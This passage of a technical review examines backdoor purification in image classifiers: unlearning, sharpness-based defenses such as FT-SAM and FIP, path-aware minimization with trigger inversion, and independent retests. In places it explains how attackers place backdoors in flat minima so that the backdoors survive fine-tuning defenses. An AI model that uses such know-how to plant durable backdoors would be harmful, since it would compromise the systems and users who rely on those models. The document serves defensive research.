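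Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which the researchers adapted for unlearning, created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights comparatively little. The two measures therefore gave conflicting predictions of how well it would resist relearning. On CIFAR-10, it resisted less well than the methods that moved the weights furthest. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance is the more reliable predictor, although connectivity-based fine-tuning resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100.

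Two new methods deliberately increase the distance from the original weights. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retained images. The other method adds a term to the training objective that rewards that distance. Both were much more resistant than the earlier methods.

Weight distortion also worked quickly. After one epoch of unlearning with it, fine-tuning without any of the forgotten images brought accuracy on those images to 61%. With a method that relies on weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, fine-tuning brought accuracy to almost 100% after one epoch of unlearning and 66% after a hundred.

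Distance did not remove the problem everywhere. On Imagenette, a dataset with larger images, the same kind of fine-tuning gave 93% accuracy on the forgotten images for SCRUB, 79% for weight distortion and 74% for the method that rewards distance, compared with 64% for the model retrained from scratch. The ranking of the methods also changed somewhat on a larger network, ResNet-34, with the same settings.

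The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on test images, which makes the success of random noise harder to interpret. Noise moves the weights, but it also damages what the network has learned, and memories of 500 odd pictures may be especially easy to damage. A backdoor is a single simple rule reinforced by thousands of training images, so it might survive noise that would erase the memory of individual pictures. We therefore can't assume these results apply to backdoors.

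### Correlation and cause

Exact purification is the only method in the backdoor experiments that trains on the real trigger, so it differs from the ordinary defenses in more than its interpolation path. Training on the trigger could both delay the backdoor's return along the path and make it harder for the model to relearn the backdoor, without either effect causing the other.

Min and colleagues themselves stress the importance of accurate supervision. BTI-DBF has to estimate the trigger. Its path differed noticeably from that of exact purification, and its models relearned the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the estimated triggers missing some features of the real ones. That would explain the poor resistance to relearning without invoking distance.

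They also don't compare, for each model, where the attack success rate rises along the path with how high it is after retuning. Their experiments would allow this, because some models purified by ordinary methods resisted relearning. The clearest case was ANP against Blended at a poisoning rate of 1%. If the path explanation is right, the backdoor should return unusually late on that model's path. A strong relationship across all the settings would be better evidence than a contrast between one idealized method and five ordinary ones.

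Distance from the original weights can't be the whole cause. If we train two networks from different random starting points on the same poisoned images, the backdoor will work in both, even though their weights will be far apart and the straight line between them will probably pass through useless networks.

Reordering a network's neurons can also move the weights a long way without changing any predictions. Further training would then proceed exactly as before, only with the neurons in a different order, so a purified model would relearn its backdoor just as fast.

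*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to protect privacy. It moves an unlearned network away from its original weights while largely preserving its predictions, which makes it harder for someone with both sets of weights to work out what the network was supposed to forget. This reduced the advantage of attackers who could see the weights by up to 92%. But the method was tested against privacy attacks, not relearning, and the argument about reordered neurons shows that protecting against one need not protect against the other.

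Distance is probably most informative when a method doesn't directly reward it. Among models fine-tuned from the same weights, a large distance then suggests that training has changed much of what the network computes. A method that does reward distance could increase it in ways that don't affect the backdoor. It also matters which weights move. FST pushes its final layer away from the old values, and its models still relearned the backdoor in every setting.

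Experiments that change the weights directly are better evidence of cause than comparisons between existing methods. In the unlearning experiments, models resisted relearning better when the researchers added noise to the weights or rewarded distance from the original ones. Min and colleagues found that their own defense, path-aware minimization, also resisted relearning better when they increased the step it takes toward the backdoored weights during training. These results make it likely that some ways of moving a model further from its original weights help. They don't show that distance itself is the reason, because noise also degrades a network and path-aware minimization also trains on estimated triggers.

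A cleaner test would vary only a model's distance from the backdoored weights. Exact purification offers a simple way to do this, because the trigger already fails halfway along its path. One could retune the network at t = 0.5 and compare it with the fully purified model at t = 1, which comes from the same training run and lies in the same direction from the backdoored weights, but twice as far away. If closeness makes relearning easy, the halfway network should relearn the backdoor faster. The reverse test would extend the path of an ordinary purified model beyond t = 1 and retune it there, as long as its clean accuracy held up.

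Distance may also matter less than the shape of the loss around the purified weights. Two models could lie equally far past the boundary where the trigger stops working, but if the loss on poisoned images falls more steeply around one of them, a few steps of retuning might make the trigger work again in that model and not in the other. Researchers who explain superficial purification by sharp and flat minima start from this local shape.

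## Sharp and flat minima as a rival explanation

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they raise it only a little. Some researchers argue that training on poisoned data leaves a network in a sharp minimum, and that purification works by moving it to a flatter one. This idea has led to effective defenses, but attackers can also train backdoors into flat minima. Models purified by a flatness-based defense also still relearn the backdoor.

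### Measuring sharpness

At a minimum the slope is zero, so curvature determines how fast the loss rises nearby. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column for every weight. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one direction in weight space. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and a small step of length r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λr².

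A simple network with only two weights multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, the loss can be written as ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a solution with zero loss. At these points the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²) and eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction along the curve of solutions, where the loss stays at zero.

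At a = b = 1, λ is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is about 100. Increasing b by 0.1 raises the loss from zero to 0.005 at the first solution and to 0.5 at the second.

Yet the two networks compute exactly the same function. Larger networks can often be rescaled in the same way, by scaling one layer up and the next one down. Sharpness therefore has the same weakness as distance, since it can change a great deal while the network's behavior stays the same.

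Most research on flatness concerns generalization, because networks in flat minima tend to do better on new data. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) notes that researchers had studied low-loss paths and sharpness separately.

### Sharpness-aware minimization and FT-SAM

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights w whose whole neighborhood has low loss. It minimizes the highest value of L(w + ε) over all changes ε no longer than a chosen radius ρ. Finding the true worst point would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

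1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

Near the sharp solution in the example, with ρ = 0.1, the uphill step changes almost only b, moving it to about 0.2 or about 0, depending on which side of the solution curve the weights are on. At b = 0.2, the second gradient reduces a slightly, while at b = 0 it does not change a. The changes to b go in opposite directions and tend to cancel, but the decreases in a add up, so the weights drift toward the flatter solution.

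Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this procedure for purification in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and called the method FT-SAM. They first examined why ordinary fine-tuning fails. In one test, 100 epochs of fine-tuning on clean images lowered the attack success rate of a Blended backdoor only from 98% to 82%. The model already fit the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed. The gradients were no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

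Those neurons did tend to have large weights, so FT-SAM lets each weight move in proportion to its size during the uphill step. With T the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the step becomes ρT²g/‖Tg‖. This disturbs the large weights most, and fine-tuning then has to find a solution that depends on them less. After FT-SAM, the neurons' weights were smaller overall, and the largest had changed the most.

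Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, FT-SAM left an average attack success rate of 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about 92% for both. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rates were 1.2% and 41.8%, but FT-SAM's clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's.

These results support the sharpness account less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues explain them mainly by the shrinking of large weights. The two solutions in the example are also equally sharp by the measure used in their scaled version of SAM, because changing a and b by fixed percentages has the same effect on ab at both. FT-SAM also changed the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning did, so its lower success rates fit the path explanation too.

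### Fisher-guided purification

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. They tracked λ while training a clean model and four backdoored ones on CIFAR-10. The values were similar early on, but after 100 epochs λ was clearly higher for all four backdoored models. They also list λ for eight finished backdoored models, where it ranges from 514 to 718.

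They also offer a theorem that the loss gradient has a larger Lipschitz constant in a backdoored model than in a clean one. This constant is an upper limit on curvature. A higher limit allows a sharper minimum but doesn't show that training will end in one, so their case depends on the measurements.

It is also unclear which loss is supposed to be sharp. Karim and colleagues describe the minima as sharper with respect to clean data, but they compute the Hessian on the training samples, which for a backdoored model include poisoned images.

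Their defense, Fisher-guided purification (FIP), fine-tunes the model on clean images with two additional penalties:

L(w) + η₁ Tr(F) + ½η₂ Σ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

The first penalty is for sharpness. Computing λ at every step would be too slow, so the researchers replace it with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so the trace is at least as large as λ. They approximate this trace with Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher information matrix F. Tr(F) is the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability the model gives to an image's correct label, averaged over the clean images. It is small when slight changes to the weights would barely affect the model's confidence in the right answers.

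The second penalty protects clean accuracy by pulling each weight wᵢ back toward its value w̄ᵢ in the backdoored model. The strength of the pull, F̄ᵢ, reflects how much the weight matters for clean images, so a weight that matters only for the trigger can move freely. Holding a model near its backdoored weights looks risky if the path explanation is right, although the risk depends largely on which weights are held.

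Most of the experiments used a faster version of FIP, which factorizes each layer's weight matrix and adjusts only its singular values. These set how strongly the layer responds along each of a fixed set of directions. A layer with 819,200 weights has only 256 singular values to tune. Purification took about 21 seconds, compared with 92 for the full version.

Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the attack success rate by an average of 95.9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.3, compared with 94.3 and 4.5 for FT-SAM. On ImageNet, FIP's average reductions were 95.4 and 2.4 points. FIP's worst result on CIFAR-10 was against a composite attack that mixes features of ordinary images, which still succeeded 14.6% of the time. The attack success rates were all measured immediately after purification, not after retuning.

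The sharpness penalty accounts for little of this success. Without it, eight attacks succeeded between 2.7% and 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% to 2.6% for the complete method. Their success rates before fine-tuning were 99% to 100%, so fine-tuning the singular values with the second penalty alone disabled most of the backdoor.

FIP made the models much flatter. On four attacks, the sharpness measure λ fell from between 564 and 716 to between 1 and 3. But the pruning defense ANP, which has no sharpness penalty, reduced λ to between 8 and 11 in the same models, a drop of about 98%. Flatness may therefore be a by-product of disabling the backdoor rather than what disables it.

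ANP is also one of the defenses whose models relearned the backdoor in most of Min and colleagues' retuning tests. This suggests that a large drop in λ doesn't protect a model from relearning the backdoor, though the comparison is indirect because each group trained its own models and their networks differed slightly.

### Backdoors in flat minima

If a backdoor needs a sharp minimum, an attacker who trains for flatness should not get a working one. Karim and colleagues found some support for this when they penalized sharpness while training a BadNets model. At the strongest setting, its attack success rate fell from 100% to 76%. But a backdoor that works on three quarters of triggered images is still serious, and after FIP its success rate was 7%, compared with 2% for the model trained without the penalty.

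*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who control all of training and use that control to place the backdoor in a flat region. When flatness was the only change, a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 had a 99.99% success rate after FT-SAM, compared with 2.5% for a backdoor trained in the usual way. FT-SAM probably had little effect because the model was already in the kind of region it searches for.

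Flatness alone did not protect this backdoor from every defense. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 29% at a low learning rate and 3% at a higher one. When Pham and colleagues added a second stage of training meant to keep later fine-tuning from erasing the backdoor, its success rate stayed at 100% after all the fine-tuning defenses in this comparison. The trigger also kept working at every point on the straight line from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had not moved the model out of the region where the backdoor works.

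Flatness can also help a backdoor survive changes in how a victim trains. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed poisoned images whose effect would persist under small changes to the weights. In one setting on CIFAR-10, this raised the attack success rate from 91% to 98%. The victims trained from scratch, so the experiment is only weak evidence about purification. But training with SAM, which searches for flat minima from the start, did not keep the backdoor out. Even the standard attack, without the new design, succeeded 80% of the time against victims who used SAM, compared with 92% under ordinary training.

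In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model with SAM. They used three perturbation budgets, where a larger budget means training for low loss over a wider neighborhood, and then purified the models. Their own defense, D3, pushes some of the weights away from their backdoored values. The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 after purification. The first column of figures is for backdoors trained without SAM.

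| Attack and defense | No SAM | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, fine-tuning | 1.5 | 26.3 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| BadNets, FT-SAM | 2.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 54.8 |
| BadNets, D3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Blended, fine-tuning | 96.1 | 71.8 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| Blended, FT-SAM | 11.6 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Blended, D3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| WaNet, fine-tuning | 17.1 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
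| WaNet, FT-SAM | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.9 |
| WaNet, D3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

FT-SAM did worse at every increase in the budget, on all three attacks. D3 stayed below 3% throughout.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave less consistent results. It removed the usual BadNets backdoor but not the flat ones, while on Blended it did better against the flat backdoors than against the usual one. The BadNets result is also hard to reconcile with that of Pham and colleagues, whose flat backdoor did not survive fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. A possible reason is that the budget is a setting for the optimizer, and the same setting may produce different amounts of flatness in different networks. Wei and colleagues did not report λ for these models, so we don't know how flat they were.

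### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts involve curvature and distance. Wei and colleagues define the backdoor loss as the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, and approximate how it changes as the weights move away from their backdoored values. If those values are a minimum of the backdoor loss, with Hessian H, then moving by a vector d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, which is at most ½λ‖d‖², where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of H. To raise the backdoor loss by Δ, a defense must therefore move the weights a distance of at least √(2Δ/λ). Dividing λ by four, which makes the minimum flatter, doubles this distance.

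The approximation holds only near the starting point, but it explains why a backdoor with a flat loss could be hard to remove, because the backdoor works across a wide region of weights. It also shows that the sharpness account conflates two kinds of flatness. Small changes to the weights preserve clean accuracy if the loss on clean images is flat, and preserve the backdoor if the backdoor loss is flat. FT-SAM and FIP are designed to flatten the clean loss, but they do not directly control the flatness of the backdoor loss because their clean images never contain the trigger.

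If a backdoored model is already in a flat minimum, the sharpness account gives a defender little to improve, while the path account implies that the defender should move the weights further from the backdoored model. D3's success favors the path account here, but it is not conclusive, because D3 and FT-SAM differ in more than how far they move the weights, and the experiment did not test whether the model could relearn the backdoor.

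The accounts also differ on relearning. If sharpness made a backdoor persist, a model purified into a flat minimum should relearn it slowly. FT-SAM seeks flat minima, yet in the main retuning test its models returned to attack success rates between 72% and 100%, so flatness on clean images is evidently not enough to prevent relearning. It might even make relearning easier, because the clean images in the retuning set would do less to stop the poisoned ones from moving the weights back.

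This failure does not rule out every explanation based on the local shape of the loss. Min and colleagues did not measure how flat the loss was around the FT-SAM models, or how steeply the loss on poisoned images falls near them. One could compute the poisoned-image loss and its gradient for models after FT-SAM and after exact purification, then check whether models with steeper gradients relearn the backdoor faster. The few FT-SAM models that largely resisted relearning, such as those attacked with LC on the two larger networks, would be a good place to start.

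SAM might also work better for purification with a different uphill step. The usual step follows the gradient on clean images, which may not point toward weights where the backdoor works. Min and colleagues replaced it with a step straight toward the backdoored model.

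## Path-aware minimization

Path-aware minimization (PAM) is the defense that Min and colleagues built on their interpolation results. It fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean images and on images with an estimated trigger, all with correct labels. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights and applies that gradient to the current weights. The attack success rate after retuning stayed below 10% in 23 of the 25 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate that Min and colleagues tested. However, the method depends on a good estimate of the trigger, and another group later got much weaker results with PAM.

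### Estimating the trigger with BTI-DBF

PAM creates its substitutes for real triggered images with BTI-DBF, a trigger inversion method from *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). BTI-DBF starts from the clean images instead of searching for a trigger class by class. It identifies which of the network's internal features ordinary classification uses, and treats the rest as the likely location of the backdoor.

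The method splits the network into its convolutional layers Sₐ, which turn an image x into features, and its final layers S_b, which turn the features into a prediction. It has three stages:

1. **Find the benign features.** A mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. With the network fixed, the defender adjusts m to minimize L(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) over the clean images, where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The features that m keeps should be enough for a correct prediction, and the features it drops should lead to a wrong one.
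2. **Train a trigger generator.** A second network G turns a clean image into a suspected triggered one. Its training minimizes ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖, while keeping G(x) within a distance τ of x. G therefore learns small changes to the image that leave the benign features alone and alter the others as much as possible.
3. **Unlearn.** The defender fine-tunes the backdoored network on x and G(x), both with the correct label, and adds a term that pulls their features together.

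The full defense then updates the generator for the changed network and unlearns again. The example commands published with Xu and colleagues' code set five such rounds. On CIFAR-10, repetition lowered the attack success rate for BadNets from 21.5% with a single round to 1.4% with the full defense, and for Blended from 31.8% to 7.9%.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the generated images made the backdoored network predict the attacker's class. The images did in all 50 trials for five of the six attacks, and in 98% of trials for the sixth. Without the mask, the rates were between 22% and 68%. The inversion took about a minute, less than a third as long as the fastest earlier method they tried.

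Finding the right class doesn't guarantee recovering the right trigger. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but that its version of the Blended trigger differed markedly from the real one. *BAN* (2024) attributes some failures to the mask, which the optimization tends to fill with ones because the first objective doesn't limit the mask's size. If every entry were 1, the second part of the generator's objective would vanish, and G could minimize the remaining part by returning every image unchanged.

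*Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BTI-DBF failed more completely against a faint trigger that covers the whole image. The network spread its predictions for the generated images almost evenly over the classes, so BTI-DBF had found no pattern that activated the backdoor.

### The algorithm

Let W₀ be the backdoored weights, W the current weights, η the learning rate and ρ a fixed step length. The training set consists of the defender's clean images and the substitute triggered images. PAM starts at W = W₀ and repeats five operations:

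1. Draw a small batch of images from the training set.
2. Compute the difference W₀ − W, which points from the current weights back to the backdoored ones.
3. Form the shifted weights W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖, which lie a distance ρ from W in that direction.
4. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at W̃.
5. Go back to W and replace it with W − ηg.

After a set number of repetitions, the current W is the purified model.

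Ordinary fine-tuning on triggered images barely changes the weights once the network labels those images correctly, because the loss is low and the gradient small. The weights may therefore stop just outside the region where the backdoor works. PAM uses the gradient at W̃, a point a distance ρ from W toward W₀. If the trigger still works at W̃, the loss there is high, and its gradient keeps pushing W away. The weights settle only when the network at W̃ also resists the substitute trigger.

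PAM is thus meant to place the purified model at least a distance ρ beyond the point on the line from W₀ where the backdoor stops working. This distance is absolute, not a fraction of the path, but it is measured along only that line.

The procedure closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also computes a gradient at a shifted point and applies it to the original weights. With plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, W₀ − W equals η times the sum of the gradients PAM has applied so far. PAM therefore steps uphill along this accumulated gradient, whereas SAM uses only the gradient of the current batch. The difference may matter most late in training, when the current gradient may carry little information about the trigger because the model already resists it. The accumulated gradient still includes the early updates that disabled the trigger.

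The update in operation 5 simplifies the gradient of PAM's objective, which Min and colleagues state as minimizing the loss at W̃. It ignores how W̃ changes with W. If W moves a small distance at right angles to the line between W and W₀, W̃ moves 1 − ρ/D times as far, where D is the current distance from W to W₀. The exact gradient would shrink the sideways part of g by the same factor, but PAM leaves it at full size. This makes little difference when D is much larger than ρ. When D is smaller than ρ, the factor is negative, so PAM moves W sideways in the opposite direction from an exact gradient step.

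### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which equals 0 in the backdoored model. The loss on triggered images with correct labels is ½(1 − w)² for w < 1 and 0 for w ≥ 1, where the trigger has no effect. The table compares an ordinary gradient update with a PAM update for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Current w | Shifted point | Ordinary update | PAM update |
|---|---|---|---|
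| 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning slows down as w approaches 1 and never passes it, while PAM continues to 1.5. Retuning would have to reduce the PAM weight by 0.5 before the trigger had any effect, but after ordinary fine-tuning the slightest reduction would be enough.

The margin can also compensate for a poor estimate of the trigger. Suppose the substitute trigger stops working at w = 0.7, but the real one works until w = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the substitute stops at 0.7, where the real backdoor is still active. PAM reaches 1.2, so it disables the real trigger too, but with a margin of only 0.2. A larger ρ might therefore improve resistance to relearning both by moving the model further away and by making up for errors in trigger inversion.

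In the first row of the table, the backdoored value is only 0.2 away, but the step toward it has length 0.5, so the shifted point overshoots it and lands at −0.3. This must happen in every run until the weights have moved further than ρ from their backdoored values. It does no harm here, because the loss keeps rising beyond the backdoored value and so produces a larger update in the right direction.

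With a different loss, overshooting could trap the model. If the loss were ½(1 − |w|)² between −1 and 1, it would peak at the backdoored value, w = 0. At w = 0.2, PAM would take the gradient at −0.3, where the slope has the opposite sign, and would move w back to 0.13. Further updates of this size would keep w near 0. Real networks evidently don't get trapped this way, since PAM removes backdoors from them. One likely reason is that cross-entropy loss grows almost linearly as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the slope on triggered images is probably similar on both sides of W₀.

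The first update has a different problem. PAM starts at W = W₀, so the difference is zero and operation 3 divides zero by zero. The published algorithm makes no exception for this case. Min and colleagues' program must handle it somehow, because in standard software the undefined result would spread to all the weights. It is unclear how, since they answered "No" to the conference checklist's question about open access to data and code.

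A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to the denominator. At the first update, W̃ then equals W₀, so the update is an ordinary gradient step. At the second, the direction back to W₀ is the direction of the first gradient. Since the weights have barely moved, W̃ is almost exactly the point that SAM would have reached from W₀ on the first batch. With this constant, PAM would begin much like SAM and move away from it as gradients accumulate.

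### Resistance to relearning

Min and colleagues gave PAM the same retuning test as the other defenses. The table shows attack success rates in percent, all measured after retuning except those in the first column of figures. The rates are averaged over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC, but the averages for CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the 1% poisoning rate leave out LC.

| Dataset, network, poisoning rate | PAM before retuning | PAM | Exact purification | Clean model | BTI-DBF |
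|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 58.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% | 1.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 61.2 |

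The comparison with BTI-DBF is the most informative because both defenses train on images from the same kind of trigger generator. On ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, the Blended attack's success rate after retuning was 99.8% with BTI-DBF and 2.7% with PAM, so estimated triggers alone don't explain PAM's resistance.

After retuning, PAM's models still had a higher attack success rate than the clean model in 16 of the 25 combinations, usually by a few percentage points. The two largest failures were both against SSBA, which succeeded 14.2% of the time on ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 3% for clean models.

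Min and colleagues write that the average success rate after retuning is below 4.5% across all three datasets. This is true of the pooled average, but the average for Tiny-ImageNet is 7.48%. They also put the loss of clean accuracy at about 2%, which fits CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. BTI-DBF lost nearly as much on those two datasets, so most of the loss probably comes from training on estimated triggers rather than from the path-aware step.

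### What the step length does

The best evidence for the step itself comes from an experiment in which Min and colleagues varied ρ and kept the attack fixed, using Blended on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The model's clean accuracy was 94.8% before purification.

| ρ | Clean accuracy after PAM (%) | ASR after PAM (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
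| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A clean model reached 8.1% in the same test, so PAM matched or beat it once ρ reached a value between 0.3 and 0.5. As ρ increased, the backdoor also returned later on the straight line to the backdoored model. The path explanation predicts this, and because only ρ changed, the result is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated defenses.

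The evidence that the path explains PAM's advantage would be stronger with a result for ρ = 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. The gap between 33.3% at ρ = 0.1 and 99.8% for BTI-DBF is large for such a short step. BTI-DBF differs from PAM in other ways, including the term that pulls features together and the repeated updates to the generator. Some of PAM's advantage could therefore come from its training procedure rather than from the path.

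Increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points, so the model made about a third more mistakes on clean images. One reason may be that PAM computes every gradient at W̃ but returns W. The clean images therefore train a network at distance ρ from the one the defender will use, and the accuracy gained may carry over less well as ρ grows.

### Is it the direction that matters?

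PAM and SAM differ mainly in the direction of the shift. Min and colleagues tested whether SAM would do as well as PAM with the same substitute images, using ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after retuning.

| Attack | BTI-DBF with SAM | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.7 → 100 | 1.1 → 3.9 |
| Blended | 42.5 → 100 | 1.7 → 2.7 |
| SSBA | 7.8 → 94.1 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
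| LC | 6.7 → 92.0 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

The researchers take this as evidence that the path to the backdoored model matters. The Blended result is weak evidence, because combining BTI-DBF with SAM hadn't removed the backdoor even before retuning. BTI-DBF alone had reduced this attack's success rate to 0%, so adding SAM made purification worse, perhaps because the settings were poorly chosen. The other three attacks give a fairer comparison, since their success rates were below 8% before retuning and at least 92% afterward.

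Even there, SAM and PAM may differ in more than the direction of the weight shift. Min and colleagues don't give the radius they used for SAM in this combination. If they used the scaled version from FT-SAM, the same nominal radius would produce a shift of a different length from PAM's. A more decisive experiment would keep PAM's step length and training schedule but shift the weights in a random direction or along the current gradient. If those models relearned the backdoor and PAM's did not, the direction toward W₀ would probably be the reason.

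### Choosing ρ without knowing the attack

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so Min and colleagues propose choosing a ρ that keeps clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, above a threshold such as 92%.

On Blended, that rule would allow ρ = 0.7, where clean accuracy was 92.1%, and the model would resist retuning just as well as at 0.5. The rule might work, but it doesn't by itself explain the ρ values in the main experiments. It also needs a new threshold for each network, since DenseNet-161 had a clean accuracy of only about 90% before purification. Without retuning results for BadNets and LC at ρ = 0.5, it is hard to tell how much PAM benefited from settings matched to the attack.

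Because layers can be rescaled without changing a network's predictions, a step of 0.5 can change one network substantially and another very little. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet used a step of 0.4 to preserve clean accuracy.

### Dependence on the estimated trigger

PAM's only information about the backdoor comes from the substitute images. If they don't activate it, as with the image-wide trigger in *Checkerboard*, the loss at W̃ may not be high even if the real backdoor still works there. Stepping toward W₀ would then provide little useful information, however large ρ was.

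The substitute doesn't have to look like the real trigger, though. PAM resisted retuning well on Blended, the attack for which *REFINE* found a clear visual mismatch. Xu and colleagues compared real and generated images by their features inside the network, and on this measure BTI-DBF came closer to the Blended trigger than any of the five earlier methods. PAM probably needs a pattern that affects the network in much the same way as the trigger, even if the pixels differ.

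### A retest by another group

The retuning test led Min and colleagues to develop PAM, and they also use it to evaluate PAM. Because the test uses a fixed amount of retuning, it can't rule out that a model with a wider margin would regain its backdoor after more epochs or with more poisoned images.

In their 2026 work on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues retested PAM with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate after retuning averaged 45.2% over ten attacks, including several with harder triggers. Even on simple triggers, PAM did worse than in the original experiments, with rates of 58.1% for BadNets and 20.0% for Blended. For SSBA, the rate was only 1.9%. With exact purification, the rate stayed at 0% for BadNets and Blended, so a purified model could pass the test.

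Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe PAM as strong on BadNets, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure. They attribute its failures to BTI-DBF's limited ability to recover triggers whose features overlap with ordinary ones. That is plausible for the harder attacks but less so for BadNets, whose patch BTI-DBF usually recovers well. PAM had also reduced the BadNets success rate to 0% before retuning. A smaller ρ or differences in how the groups trained their networks might explain the gap. The backdoored models in the retest started with about 90% to 91% accuracy on clean images for these two attacks, compared with 94% to 95% in the original experiments.

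The retest also included the altered-trigger attack of Min and colleagues, which imitates the effect of retuning without changing the weights. After PAM, the attack succeeded 11.0% of the time on BadNets and 0.2% on Blended, close to the 7.1% and 0% after exact purification. Against BTI-DBF's models, it succeeded 61.4% and 76.9% of the time. PAM therefore kept most of its advantage on simple triggers when the attacker could not change the weights.

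## Shared adversarial unlearning

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) purifies a model without estimating the trigger. For each clean image, it looks for a small change that makes the backdoored model and the model being purified give the same wrong label. It then trains the model being purified until the two disagree. SAU suppresses most backdoors well but sometimes greatly reduces clean accuracy. It compares only the two models' predictions, so it doesn't require the purified weights to end up far from the backdoored ones.

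### Which adversarial examples matter

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Let x be an image with correct label y, and let S be the set of changes that count as small. Then x + ε is an adversarial example for a model if ε is in S and the model gives it a label other than y. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples with or without a backdoor.

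If S includes the change a trigger makes, every triggered image that fools the model is also an adversarial example. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a backdoored model's adversarial examples also behave much like its triggered images. A defender who can't find the trigger could therefore use adversarial training, which trains the model to resist every change in S. I-BAU instead trains the model to resist a single change that misleads it on many images at once. This suits a fixed patch better than a trigger that varies from image to image.

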